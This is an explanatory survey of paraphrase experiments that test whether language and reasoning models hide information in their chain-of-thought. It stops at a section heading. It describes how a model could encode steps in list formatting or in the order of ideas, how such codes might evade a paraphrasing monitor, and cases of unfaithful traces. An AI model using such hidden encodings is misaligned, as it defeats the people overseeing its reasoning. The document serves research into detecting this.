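# Paraphrase tests on chain-of-thought: what the experiments on language and reasoning models found

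## What a paraphrase test looks for in written reasoning

In a paraphrase test, an experimenter takes the reasoning a language model wrote before answering, has another model reword it, and measures whether answers stay as accurate. If the reasoning helps because of its meaning, a faithful rewording should help about as much. A clear fall in accuracy would suggest that the wording itself carried something useful that a human reader would miss.

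Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers, and a pass has room for only a limited number of computation steps that depend on earlier ones. Writing lets the model carry out more of these steps, because every token it has written becomes input to later passes. The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is its chain of thought, which some sources call a "scratchpad" or "extended thinking". A reasoning trace is one particular chain of thought.

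Developers first train a network to predict large amounts of existing text, which produces a base model. They can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples until it imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. A reasoning model is one trained to write long reasoning traces, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or else by fine-tuning on traces from a model trained that way. Training pressure is anything in training that rewards or penalises a property of the trace, and it can be indirect. Even when the grade depends only on the answer, reinforcement learning tends to strengthen any property of the text that leads to more correct answers, whether or not a person could notice it.

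The worry that a model might hide information in its reasoning predates today's reasoning models. Ray's August 2022 post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, described a hypothetical system that does this to perform better at its task. Steganography is the practice of concealing a message inside something that looks innocent. Ray argued that natural language offers many ways to express the same content ("I'm hungry", "I could use a snack"), which leaves room for a pattern no reader would notice, and that training for end results pushes a model to exploit any pattern that raises its score, even if it has no intention to deceive. Ray sketched an experiment but did not demonstrate the effect. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, give a sharper version of the argument, which they credit partly to Ray. Fine-tuning usually rewards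 correct answers, but it may also penalise some of the reasoning steps that lead to them, because they make the text too long or because users dislike them. A model under both pressures would gain from keeping those steps but hiding them.

### Encoded reasoning and the list-marker example

Encoded reasoning is information in a trace that helps the model reach its answer but is not part of the text's ordinary meaning. As Roger and Greenblatt describe it, the model encodes an intermediate step by choosing one word or phrase where several would have served equally well. Later in the same text, it decodes that step and answers more accurately than it could have without it.

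Suppose a model is solving a counting problem whose last step depends on whether a number fixed near the start is odd or even. The model computes this within a forward pass and never writes it down. It formats its next few remarks as a bulleted list if the number is even and as a numbered list if it is odd. Several paragraphs later, when the odd and even cases need different steps, the list is still in the input, and the model takes the even branch after a bulleted list and the odd branch after a numbered one. A person reading along sees tidy notes and, later, a correct choice of branch with no stated reason, because the layout carried the one bit needed to make that choice.

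If a paraphraser, a language model that rewords the trace but keeps its content, turns every list into bullets, all the remarks survive but the bit is lost. The model then takes the even branch every time, so if odd and even numbers are equally common and nothing else in the trace reveals the answer, it gets about half of these problems wrong. Choosing the list style by coin flip does the same damage. Consistently swapping the two styles works less well. A model that continues from the swapped text will pick the wrong branch nearly every time, but a new model trained on swapped traces can learn the reversed rule and lose nothing. Because changing the wording is not always enough, a paraphraser has to standardise or randomise it.

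The list markers are a surface code, which is encoded reasoning in wording, punctuation or layout that a paraphrase can erase. The model could also encode the same bit in a meaning-level code, which uses the choice of ideas or their order. It might give a small worked example before the general formula when the number is even, and after it when the number is odd. A faithful paraphrase keeps the ideas in order, so it also keeps the code. One commenter on Ray's post thought meaning-level codes were more likely than surface codes, because language models learn grammar much more firmly than they learn what to talk about, so training would change the ideas more easily than the grammar.

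Published terms do not quite match this division. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, distinguish syntactic encodings, in punctuation, spacing or capital letters, from semantic ones. Yet their example of a semantic encoding is a fixed mapping from arithmetic operations to harmless-looking function words, which a paraphraser could easily replace. "Encoded reasoning" also has more than one meaning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use it interchangeably with "steganographic reasoning". *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) separates the terms and reserves "encoded" for reasoning that is openly illegible rather than disguised as innocuous text. The taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in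 LLMs* classes both as encoded reasoning. Openly illegible text is easy to spot without an experiment, so the paraphrase test is most useful for traces that read normally.

### What rewording cannot detect

A trace is unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Encoded reasoning is one way this happens, and people often confuse it with three others.

In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on its answer before the trace begins or soon after, and the text only justifies it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looked for this by cutting traces short and by inserting mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, that half probably did not determine it.

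A trace can also leave out an influence on the answer. Lanham and colleagues cite earlier work by Turpin and others in which biased examples in the prompt steered a model's answers, but its traces gave other explanations and never mentioned the examples. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's published safety report on the model, describes a case from ordinary training. On roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions in training, partly trained versions of the model reasoned unfaithfully. Typically the trace settled confidently on one answer and the final output gave another. Anthropic's best guess was that the model had recognised the question and returned the correct answer from memory. Such a trace omits the source of the answer, but its wording need not contain any code.

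The remaining possibility is computation inside the network that never reaches the text. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such reasoning as silent, with no written intermediate steps. The trace may still matter, because its tokens give the network more forward passes to compute in, but then almost any tokens would work as well. Lanham and colleagues checked for this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots. The list-marker example also involves some silent computation, since the model determines whether the number is odd or even without writing it down. It counts as encoded reasoning because the result then passes through the text, where later forward passes can build on it. Roger and Greenblatt argue that this could make encoded reasoning more powerful than anything a model can do within a single forward pass.

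A paraphrase test can detect only one of these four, encoded reasoning, and only when the paraphrase erases the code. Rewording a post-hoc justification does not change an answer that was already settled. Biased examples stay in the prompt when the trace is reworded, so they still affect the answer. A reworded trace of similar length allows about as many forward passes for silent computation as the original. In all three cases accuracy should stay the same, as it should when the trace is perfectly faithful.

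Liu and colleagues accordingly assign a separate measurement to each failure. They remove the trace to detect post-hoc reasoning, substitute reasoning from an unrelated task to detect silent computation, and paraphrase to detect encoded reasoning. Their paraphrase measure uses probabilities in place of right and wrong answers:

$$\text{Para} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-\left(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}}\right)}$$

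Here $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability the model assigns to its answer after the original trace, and $p_{\text{para}}$ is the probability it assigns to the same answer after the reworded one. A score of zero means rewording made no difference, and a score near −1 means the answer became very unlikely. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 scores about −0.91. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 scores about −0.36, so the scale exaggerates small changes when the model was nearly certain at first.

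### The designs and their predictions

Most paraphrase tests compare accuracies, often as pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single sampled attempt. Here $A_0$ is accuracy with no trace, $A_{\text{orig}}$ is accuracy with the original traces, and $A_{\text{para}}$ is accuracy with reworded ones. The benefit of reasoning is $A_{\text{orig}} - A_0$. $A_{\text{para}}$ should stay close to $A_{\text{orig}}$ if no surface code contributes to this benefit, and should drop to about $A_0$ if a surface code supplies all of it and the paraphraser erases that code. For example, accuracies of 40% with no trace, 90% with the original traces and 65% with reworded ones would suggest that wording accounts for half the benefit, as long as the paraphraser did no other harm.

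In a **rewrite-and-continue test**, the experimenter rewords part or all of a trace, and the same model continues from the reworded text to an answer. Lanham and colleagues reworded the beginning of each trace, first one sentence, then two, and so on, and let the model write the rest. They did not reword whole traces, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer and the model would repeat it. They withheld the question from the paraphraser to keep it from helping to solve the problem. They predicted that accuracy would fall if the benefit of reasoning came from its phrasing, and in 2023 they found almost no drop. This test can miss information hidden in the phrasing, because the model writes the continuation in its own words. If it can work out the hidden result again, it can encode it again after the reworded part.

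**Rewording after every step** closes that gap. The model writes a paragraph and stops, the paraphraser rewords it, and the model continues from the new version without seeing the original. Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing at several points in a long chain of thought so that very little hidden information can pass from one stretch to the next. They also wanted the paraphraser to be weaker than the model under test, too weak to read a hidden code and preserve it. If the model relies on a code hidden in its wording, its accuracy should now fall at every point where it would have used the code. Otherwise, accuracy should hold.

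Performance may also fall because the paraphrased text distracts the model, even if the model never used a code. It has to continue reasoning from text unlike anything it would have written, in a style that moves further from its own with each round. A fair comparison needs a control in which the model stops and restarts at the same points but gets its own words back. A rewrite-and-continue test has a milder form of the same problem.

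A **train-on-paraphrase test** avoids the interruptions. In Anthropic's version, as Anwar and colleagues describe it, researchers collect traces from a model after reinforcement learning, reword them with another model, and fine-tune one copy of the corresponding base model on the originals and another on the reworded versions. Each copy then solves new problems from start to finish in the style it has learned, without any rewording along the way. If the original reasoning relied on a surface code, the copy trained on reworded traces should score lower because its training data didn't contain the code. Otherwise, the two copies should score about the same. Their scores were very close when Anthropic ran the test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

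This design tests copies of a base model trained on the traces, rather than the model that may have developed a code, so the result depends on what a base model can learn from a limited set of examples. Anwar and colleagues list ways the comparison can mislead in both directions. The two copies can score alike even though the original model used a code, either because the code survived the paraphrase or because the copy trained on the original traces never learned to use it. They can also score differently when there was no code, if the paraphraser dropped reasoning steps or produced text that is harder to learn from.

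## The 2023 test: rewriting the reasoning of a prompted model

Lanham and colleagues published their paraphrase experiment in July 2023, when language models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Models trained to reason, and paraphrase tests on them, came later. The 2023 result therefore describes an older kind of model, but its details still matter because several later studies copied the test and because the model barely needed the reasoning on most of the tasks.

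### The model, the questions and the traces

The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Its developers trained it to predict text, then fine-tuned it as a helpful assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a second network, the preference model, learns which replies people prefer, and its scores serve as the grades. Lanham and colleagues thought such training could lead a model to reason in a code through the same two pressures that Roger and Greenblatt describe, to keep the text short and to disguise reasoning that the preference model scores low. Both pressures were probably weak here because nobody had trained the model to write long reasoning traces.

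The researchers chose eight multiple-choice tasks where they expected reasoning to help, from school science to algebra. They gave the model a question and its answer options, followed by the words "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote a trace. In a second message, they asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They collected 100 traces per question, with some randomness in the choice of each token, so the traces for one question differed. A program split the traces into sentences, and each sentence counted as a step. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

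In one algebra question, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of the whole population that has at least four. The model states the two percentages in the first two sentences of its trace, multiplies them in the third to get 7.2%, and names the matching option in the fourth.

### How the rewording worked

The same 175-billion-parameter model apparently did the paraphrasing, since the paper names a different model only for a companion test that inserts mistakes. Its instructions were to rewrite a piece of text, "conveying exactly the same information but using different wording".

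The researchers reworded the opening of the trace, extending the reworded part by one sentence each run, then let the model write the rest and asked for the answer as before.

How much a run can reveal depends on where the rewording stops. In the television example, rewording the first two sentences leaves the multiplication for the model to do, and it can do that from the plain meaning of the text even if the rewording has erased a code. Once the first three sentences are reworded, the text already contains "7.2%" and the model only has to find the matching option, so a code would make little difference. The most informative runs stop the rewording after the model has done some of the work but before it has written down the result, and a four-sentence trace has few such points.

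The choice of paraphraser also matters. The model reworded its own reasoning in this test, whereas Roger and Greenblatt later recommended a weaker paraphraser. In the paper's sample paraphrase, of a trace comparing light with sound, one sentence changed only by losing a comma, and the facts stayed in the same order. A code in the choice or order of facts would have survived this paraphrase, and so would some surface codes.

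The same sample also contains the other kind of error, an omission. The original trace concluded that being waves was the *only* thing light and sound had in common, and it named an answer option. The paraphrase dropped the word "only" and the answer option. Omissions like these should lower accuracy, if they have any effect, so they cannot explain why accuracy held up.

### Accuracy after rewording

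Lanham and colleagues report that accuracy after rewording closely matched accuracy with the original traces on almost all tasks, however much of the trace they reworded. They plot one curve per task and give no numbers for the reworded condition. They conclude that the phrasing is unlikely to carry information responsible for the accuracy gains.

That conclusion depends on the reasoning trace improving accuracy. The paper reports each task's accuracy with and without a trace, and for most tasks the difference is small.

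| Task | Questions | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) | Gain (points) | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28 | 43 | +15.3 | 0.44 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59 | 63 | +4.4 | 0.11 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68 | 71 | +3.8 | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82 | 84 | +2.7 | 0.07 |
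| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 88 | 90 | +2.3 | 0.05 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from China's civil service exam | 42 | 43 | +1.0 | 0.26 |
| ARC Easy | School science | 96 | 96 | +0.8 | 0.02 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71 | 66 | −4.7 | 0.12 |

If the whole benefit of reasoning came from a code in its surface wording, and paraphrasing erased that code, accuracy on AQuA would drop from 43% to 28%, which would be easy to see. Accuracy would drop by less than one point on ARC Easy and by two or three points on the other science tasks. Drops that small are hard to see on Lanham and colleagues' plot, where the accuracy axis is marked from 40% to 100%. A code that supplied only half the benefit would cause even smaller drops. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the model less accurate, so there was no benefit for paraphrasing to remove.

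The truncation score in the last column measures how much the answer depended on the trace, whether the trace helped or hurt. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, asked the model for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the complete trace. They plotted this share against the amount of trace the model had seen and took the area above the curve as the score. A score of 0.02 means that about 98% of answers already matched, averaged over all the cutting points. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the two ARC tasks and OpenBookQA, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers inserted mistakes into the traces instead.

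AQuA is therefore the only task on which unchanged accuracy is very informative, because the answers depended on the trace and rewording parts of it did not remove the benefit. On LogiQA, the traces often changed the answer, but nearly as often for the worse as for the better, so accuracy hardly moved. A code could have influenced many individual answers on LogiQA with almost no effect on average accuracy.

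In the test that replaced the trace with rows of dots, Lanham and colleagues varied the number of dots from zero to the length of the longest trace they had sampled for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had seen little such text in training. If longer input alone does not help, the 15-point gain on AQuA must come from something in the text, either its meaning or its wording. The dots are an imperfect control, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) cites evidence that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements, and it uses a single ellipsis instead of the long rows.

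Even without containing any code, the wording might also help the model answer better, because a careful, methodical tone could lead it to imitate a careful writer. Lanham and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it, since earlier work had found evidence against it. A paraphrase would probably keep the tone, so their experiment could not have detected the effect.

The paper reports the paraphrase experiment only for its largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, and this made most of the tasks less informative than they might have been. The researchers also compared models of several sizes by how often the answer changed once the model had reasoned. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than models of any other size on every task except AQuA and LogiQA. Paraphrasing its traces would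 have been a harder test on those six tasks, because it depended on them more than the other models did.

### Agreement with the original answer

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. Lanham and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model gave the same answer after the reworded trace as after the original. As a baseline, they used the probability that two independently sampled traces for the same question would lead to the same answer.

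Suppose this baseline is 50% for some question. If the original trace's progress is in its meaning, a reworded opening preserves that progress. Agreement should then start near 50% when only the first sentence is kept in reworded form, and rise as more of the trace is kept. If the progress is in a code, the researchers expected agreement to stay flat or fall as more reworded sentences are kept. Paraphrasing part of the trace would corrupt the coded message, so the model would have to reconstruct the lost reasoning in its continuation, much as if it were starting again. A longer reworded opening would not bring the answer closer to the original one, and it could reduce agreement by leaving fewer sentences in which to redo the work.

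On most tasks, agreement instead rose smoothly for most of the trace. The early part of the rise is better evidence than the late part, because the result is often stated plainly near the end of a trace, and agreement would rise there whether or not the text contained a code.

AQuA and LogiQA were slight exceptions. In their six-sentence traces, agreement was flatter over the early steps than in shorter traces. Lanham and colleagues did not rule out encoded reasoning here, but argued that any such reasoning was not an important source of accuracy, because accuracy had held up after rewording. This argument is good for AQuA, where reasoning added 15 points of accuracy, but weak for LogiQA, where it added only one point and accuracy could barely have fallen even if rewording had removed encoded reasoning.

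The truncation results suggest a more ordinary explanation, at least for AQuA. When the researchers cut AQuA traces short without rewording them, the model's answer seldom matched its final answer until the last two sentences. The early sentences probably set out the problem, as they do in the television example, and leave the answer open. If so, keeping them would do little to determine the answer, whether or not they were reworded. The paper doesn't report a simple control that would have settled the matter, which is to let the model continue from the same opening in its original wording and see whether agreement is just as flat.

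### Replications on other prompted models

Two studies repeated the paraphrase test on other models that reasoned only when prompted. They count how many answers changed but don't report accuracy after rewording, which was the main measure in the 2023 test.

In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reworded the whole reasoning, using almost the same prompt as in the 2023 test, and Llama 2 then answered again. Exact figures are available for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The researchers sampled ten reasoning traces per question and took the majority answer. Rewording a randomly chosen trace behind that answer changed 6.1% of answers. The figure was 1.8% for the most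 probable trace and 1.2% for the trace chosen by the researchers' own method, which favours traces that fit the question and answer closely. Under that method, smaller versions of Llama 2 changed about 4% of their answers.

The same study found that inserting mistakes changed between 61% and 71% of answers on StrategyQA. Yeo and colleagues had filtered the edits first, however, so the two results are weaker evidence than they appear that the model followed the meaning of its traces and ignored their wording. They kept a paraphrase only if it still led to the same answer, and a mistake only if it led to a different one, which pushes both numbers in the expected direction. How much this distorts the paraphrase result depends on which model checked the edits. If it was Llama 2, the filter would have removed the cases the test is meant to find. If it was GPT-3.5, as the paper's discussion of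 limitations suggests, the filter would mostly have removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. The study also reworded the whole trace, which the 2023 experiment avoided, and this makes the model more likely to give the same answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran all four of the 2023 tests on eleven open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. They complained that comparison was difficult because the original paper had neither named its model nor released its code. Their results seem much less consistent with the view that only meaning matters. Rewording left between 32% and 100% of answers unchanged, depending on the model and task. The table shows the share of answers that each edit changed in four of the 55 model-task combinations.

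| Model and task | Cutting the trace short (%) | Filler (%) | Inserted mistakes (%) | Rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, logical deduction | 60 | 67 | 62 | 68 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, causal judgement | 18 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 32 | 38 | 26 | 41 |
| GPT-2, logical deduction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model relies on the meaning of its trace, an inserted mistake should change its answer more often than a faithful rewording. In the first three rows, rewording changed at least as many answers as mistakes did. This is weak evidence that wording mattered as much as content, because the models were hardly solving the tasks. In 50 of the 55 combinations, accuracy with a trace was within ten points of guessing, so there was little benefit from reasoning that a code in the wording could explain. On a common-sense task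 called ComVE, reasoning greatly reduced accuracy, and the larger Llama 2 chat model fell from 94% without a trace to 48% with one.

The results also varied considerably when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on ComVE with seven of the models, because each run produced different traces. The 2023 experiment had a baseline for how often an answer changes when the model writes its trace again, but they give none, so much of the apparent effect of rewording could be this variation.

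GPT-2, a small model from 2019, shows the opposite problem, because it got the best results in the study by ignoring its written reasoning. Rewording the reasoning left its answers unchanged 100% of the time on four tasks and 98% of the time on the fifth, but cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with filler or adding mistakes also made almost no difference. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that such tests, including the 2023 experiment, depend on the model needing its written reasoning to answer correctly. Where reasoning adds little, the tests cannot distinguish a model that follows its written reasoning from one that works directly from the question.

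*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) bases its faithfulness scores on $\Delta$, the size of the change in a model's prediction after an edit to its reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is $\Delta$ for truncation, filler and inserted mistakes, but $1 - \Delta$ for paraphrasing. A model that ignores its reasoning therefore scores 0 on the first three tests and 1 on the paraphrase test. A high paraphrase score is informative only when the other scores show that the model uses its reasoning.

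Some evidence suggests that training a model to do better on one of the four tests can lower its score on another. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports experiments that trained models on one test and then measured the others. With ordinary fine-tuning, training on truncation, filler or mistakes raised the scores on all three of those tests but lowered the paraphrase score by between 0.015 and 0.058. This is probably because a model that depends more on its trace reacts more to any edit, including a harmless one. The effect was small, and it did not hold consistently under a second training method, which uses pairs of better and worse outputs. With that method, the paraphrase score changed by less than 0.02, sometimes up and sometimes down.

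Other researchers have used the paraphrase test as a general detector of unfaithful reasoning, with modest success. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) evaluated it on traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The test scored between 4 and 26 on a set of logic questions and between 22 and 30 on a second dataset. Low scores are unsurprising, because encoded reasoning is the only kind of unfaithfulness that rewording can expose.

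## Rewriting the reasoning of models trained to reason

The prompted models wrote a few sentences, but a reasoning model may write for pages as it tries approaches, checks results and backtracks, so its answers should depend more on the text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports a rewrite-and-continue test on nine openly available reasoning models, most of which became less accurate. Losing information encoded in the exact wording would produce that result, but so would a change of style or a careless paraphrase.

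### Nine models and seven ways to disturb a trace

The researchers kept 600 olympiad mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine models had answered correctly, so that they could attribute later failures to their own interference. They cut each model's correct trace at paragraph breaks about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through. At each cut they changed the text in one of seven ways, threw away the rest of the original trace, and let the same model continue.

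One of the seven changes was a paraphrase of everything before the cut, written by Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary language model rather than a reasoning model. It was instructed to use different words but keep every piece of information and the order of the steps, so a code carried by the meaning of the text would probably survive.

The other six changes affected only the last step before the cut. In the mildest, the same Qwen model wrote one correct step of its own. The other five used random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step, a false mathematical statement, and the first sentence of a trace about an unrelated topic.

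They sampled eight continuations from each altered trace, about 2.9 million in total. Their main measure is majority robustness, the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reach the correct answer. This measure can understate a loss of accuracy. If each continuation independently has an 80% chance of being right, at least five of eight will be right about 94% of the time, so a model whose accuracy fell from 100% to 80% would lose only about six points of majority robustness.

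The appendix gives figures for each model, labelled only "robustness metrics", that appear to be stricter. They fit the share of single continuations that were correct, or pass@1 from the altered trace. For example, one logic score has a mean of 1.000 and a standard deviation of 0.020. One wrong answer among 2,608 continuations (eight for each of 326 problems) would give these values. Majority robustness over 326 problems could not produce them, because a single failed problem would lower the mean to 0.997.

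### How far accuracy fell

Von Recum and colleagues don't report how accurate the models are when they continue from the same openings in their own words, so rewording may not have caused some of the measured loss. Every model had solved every problem once, but a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. For example, if a model always solves half of a set of problems and has a 60% chance of solving each of the others, and researchers keep only the problems it solves on one attempt, it will solve about 85% of those when it starts them again, even if nobody rewords its reasoning. Continuing from a correct opening should reduce this loss but may not remove it.

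The closest substitute is the condition that adds one correct step, which interrupts the model at the same points but keeps nearly all of the model's own wording. It is an imperfect control because a step from another model could help or distract. The table shows accuracy after rewording at the earliest cut, with the difference from the added-step condition in brackets. The last column gives the change in trace length after rewording, averaged over all five cuts.

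| Model | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Logic (%) | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 79.1 (−6.0) | 66.7 (−11.5) | 72.8 (+8.2) | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 86.3 (−11.1) | 72.5 (−17.3) | 82.0 (−13.4) | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 77.9 (−15.4) | 55.5 (−24.3) | 84.5 (−9.6) | −61% |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | 80.4 (−18.9) | 75.6 (−13.6) | 85.6 (−11.8) | +238% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 81.3 (−17.7) | 70.1 (−20.8) | 91.3 (−8.0) | −62% |
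| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 91.3 (−0.6) | 85.9 (−0.6) | 91.8 (−3.4) | +331% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 83.2 (−15.6) | 77.2 (−14.4) | 93.6 (−6.0) | −35% |
| EXAONE-Deep 32B | 99.5 (−0.1) | 97.3 (−1.0) | 99.7 (+0.4) | −22% |
| QwQ 32B | 99.1 (−0.3) | 91.9 (−1.1) | 98.6 (−1.1) | −44% |

The control greatly changes the estimated effect of rewording for some models. On science problems it had already solved, R1-Distill-Llama 8B got 79.8% of the continuations right after the added step and 55.5% after rewording. Rewording therefore explains at most about 24 points of the loss of over 44 points.

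The five models with "R1-Distill" in their names learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They lost between 6 and 18 points in mathematics, and Llama-Nemotron lost 19. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, EXAONE-Deep and QwQ lost less than one point. Size does not explain the difference, since one of the affected models is as large as EXAONE-Deep and QwQ.

Von Recum and colleagues say that rewording caused the most consistent drop of their seven changes, though some models were affected more by another change. EXAONE-Deep, for example, was barely affected by rewording but completed only 48.7% of mathematics continuations correctly after the opening of an unrelated trace. At the earliest cut in mathematics, however, rewording harmed five of the nine models more than any other change did.

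Faithfully paraphrasing those models' reasoning hurt their accuracy more than inserting a wrong step did. R1-Distill-Qwen 14B got 98.8% of mathematics continuations right after a wrong step, compared with 81.3% after rewording. The researchers also inserted up to five successive wrong steps into logic traces cut at 30%, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The 14B model ended at 93.4% and R1-Distill-Qwen 32B at 94.7%, compared with 93.9% and 94.9% after a single rewording at the same cut.

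The comparison is slightly uneven because rewording changes everything before the cut, while a mistake changes only one step. The result still goes against the simple prediction that a model relying on meaning should react more to mistakes than to changes of wording.

At every cut point, R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B did better on logic after its trace was reworded, probably because the paraphraser improved the reasoning. Unlike Lanham and colleagues, von Recum and colleagues gave their paraphraser the problem as well as the trace, and a 32-billion-parameter model could easily improve the reasoning of one with 1.5 billion. Similar improvements may have offset part of the loss from rewording in other models.

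The loss was also smaller when the researchers reworded more of the trace. Averaged over the nine models, mathematics accuracy was 9.5 points below the added-step condition when they reworded the first 10%. The difference shrank to 6.9, 4.8, 3.2 and 2.2 points at the later cuts.

Even the 1.5B model had solved these problems, so harder ones might show larger losses. The study also doesn't measure accuracy without a trace ($A_0$), so we can't tell what share of the benefit of reasoning disappeared.

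### Fewer doubts

Von Recum and colleagues think the paraphraser removed the words a reasoning model uses to question itself. In their sample problem, the goal is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it. The original trace begins with "Okay" and "Hmm", represents the number by its two digits, and then includes the question of whether there might be a simpler way. The paraphrase drops the interjections, calls the number $N$, and replaces the question with a decision to use $N$ directly for simplicity.

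To measure doubt across the traces, the researchers had a language model label whether each sentence indicated an error or irrelevant material in the earlier reasoning. Its labels agreed well with those of four human annotators on 400 sentences. Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed traces, 6.8% in the reworded text and 7.6% in what the models wrote afterwards, so the models apparently continued in the more confident style. After the other changes, doubt rose, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

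According to this explanation, the model continues in a confident voice, checks itself less, stops sooner and misses more mistakes. The average figures for doubt fit this, but they do not show whether doubt fell most in the models that lost the most accuracy. Trace length can be compared model by model, and that comparison counts against the explanation.

Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces after rewording. QwQ's traces were 44% shorter, but its accuracy hardly changed. Llama-Nemotron lost the most accuracy in mathematics even though its traces more than tripled in length, so stopping too early did not cause its loss. Adding a correct step lengthened its traces by only 9%, so the tripling was not a general reaction to interruption.

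Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote much longer traces, but it did so after every kind of change. Adding a correct step, for example, lengthened them by 404%. The increase after rewording is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to rewording.

Part of the reported shortening may come from how the researchers measured length. Before comparing a trace's length with the original's, they subtract the text they inserted. If that includes the whole reworded opening, a trace cut at the halfway point would appear 50% shorter even if the model continued exactly as it had originally. This could explain QwQ's result, but not all the shortening at the earliest cut, where the reworded part is only a tenth of the trace and the paper reports a fall of 59% to 61% in four out of five models.

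Other evidence makes it plausible that checking adds a few points of accuracy. *VERS* (2026) reports a test on 387 questions in which a model reasoned until four successive readings of its current answer agreed. Making it stop there and write its answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with letting it continue (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). The drop was 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong. So the reasoning that comes after the answer seems settled corrects some errors, though the benefit in this test is smaller than the 15 to 18 points that several models lost in mathematics when their reasoning was reworded.

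*Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) examined individual words in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, one of the models that rewording harmed. It compared 16 traces for each question and found that words marking a transition in the reasoning can raise accuracy by leading to further work. But the model chose these words itself, so they may partly be a sign of better reasoning rather than a cause of the higher accuracy.

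### Putting one "Wait" back

Von Recum and colleagues tested their explanation more directly on the logic problems by adding the word "Wait" after each change, before the model continued. They measured the effect on majority robustness, averaged over the nine models.

| Point at which the trace was cut | Gain after rewording (points) | Gain after an added correct step (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.03 | 0.57 |
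| 30% | 1.97 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Three points is a substantial part of the loss at the earliest cut, where logic accuracy in single continuations was 5.0 points lower after rewording than after an added step. The comparison is rough because majority robustness and single-continuation accuracy are different measures. At the last cut, accuracy was still 1.4 points lower after rewording than after an added step, and "Wait" restored almost none of that loss.

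"Wait" seems to help a model recover from many kinds of disturbance, and rewording may be just one of them. At the earliest cut, the word gained 20.5 points after the opening of an unrelated trace and 3.2 points after a Wikipedia paragraph, which had not removed any doubt from the model's own text. It did little after a correct added step, so it did not improve every continuation.

However, one word is a weak way to restore a style, because it prompts only a single check and leaves the confident opening in the input for the model to imitate. The experiment also left out science, where rewording had hurt performance most, with an average loss of 11.6 points at the earliest cut. A stronger test would have the paraphraser reword the trace but keep every hesitation and self-correction. Another useful test would delete only the expressions of doubt from the original trace and leave the other words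 unchanged.

### Whether the models notice

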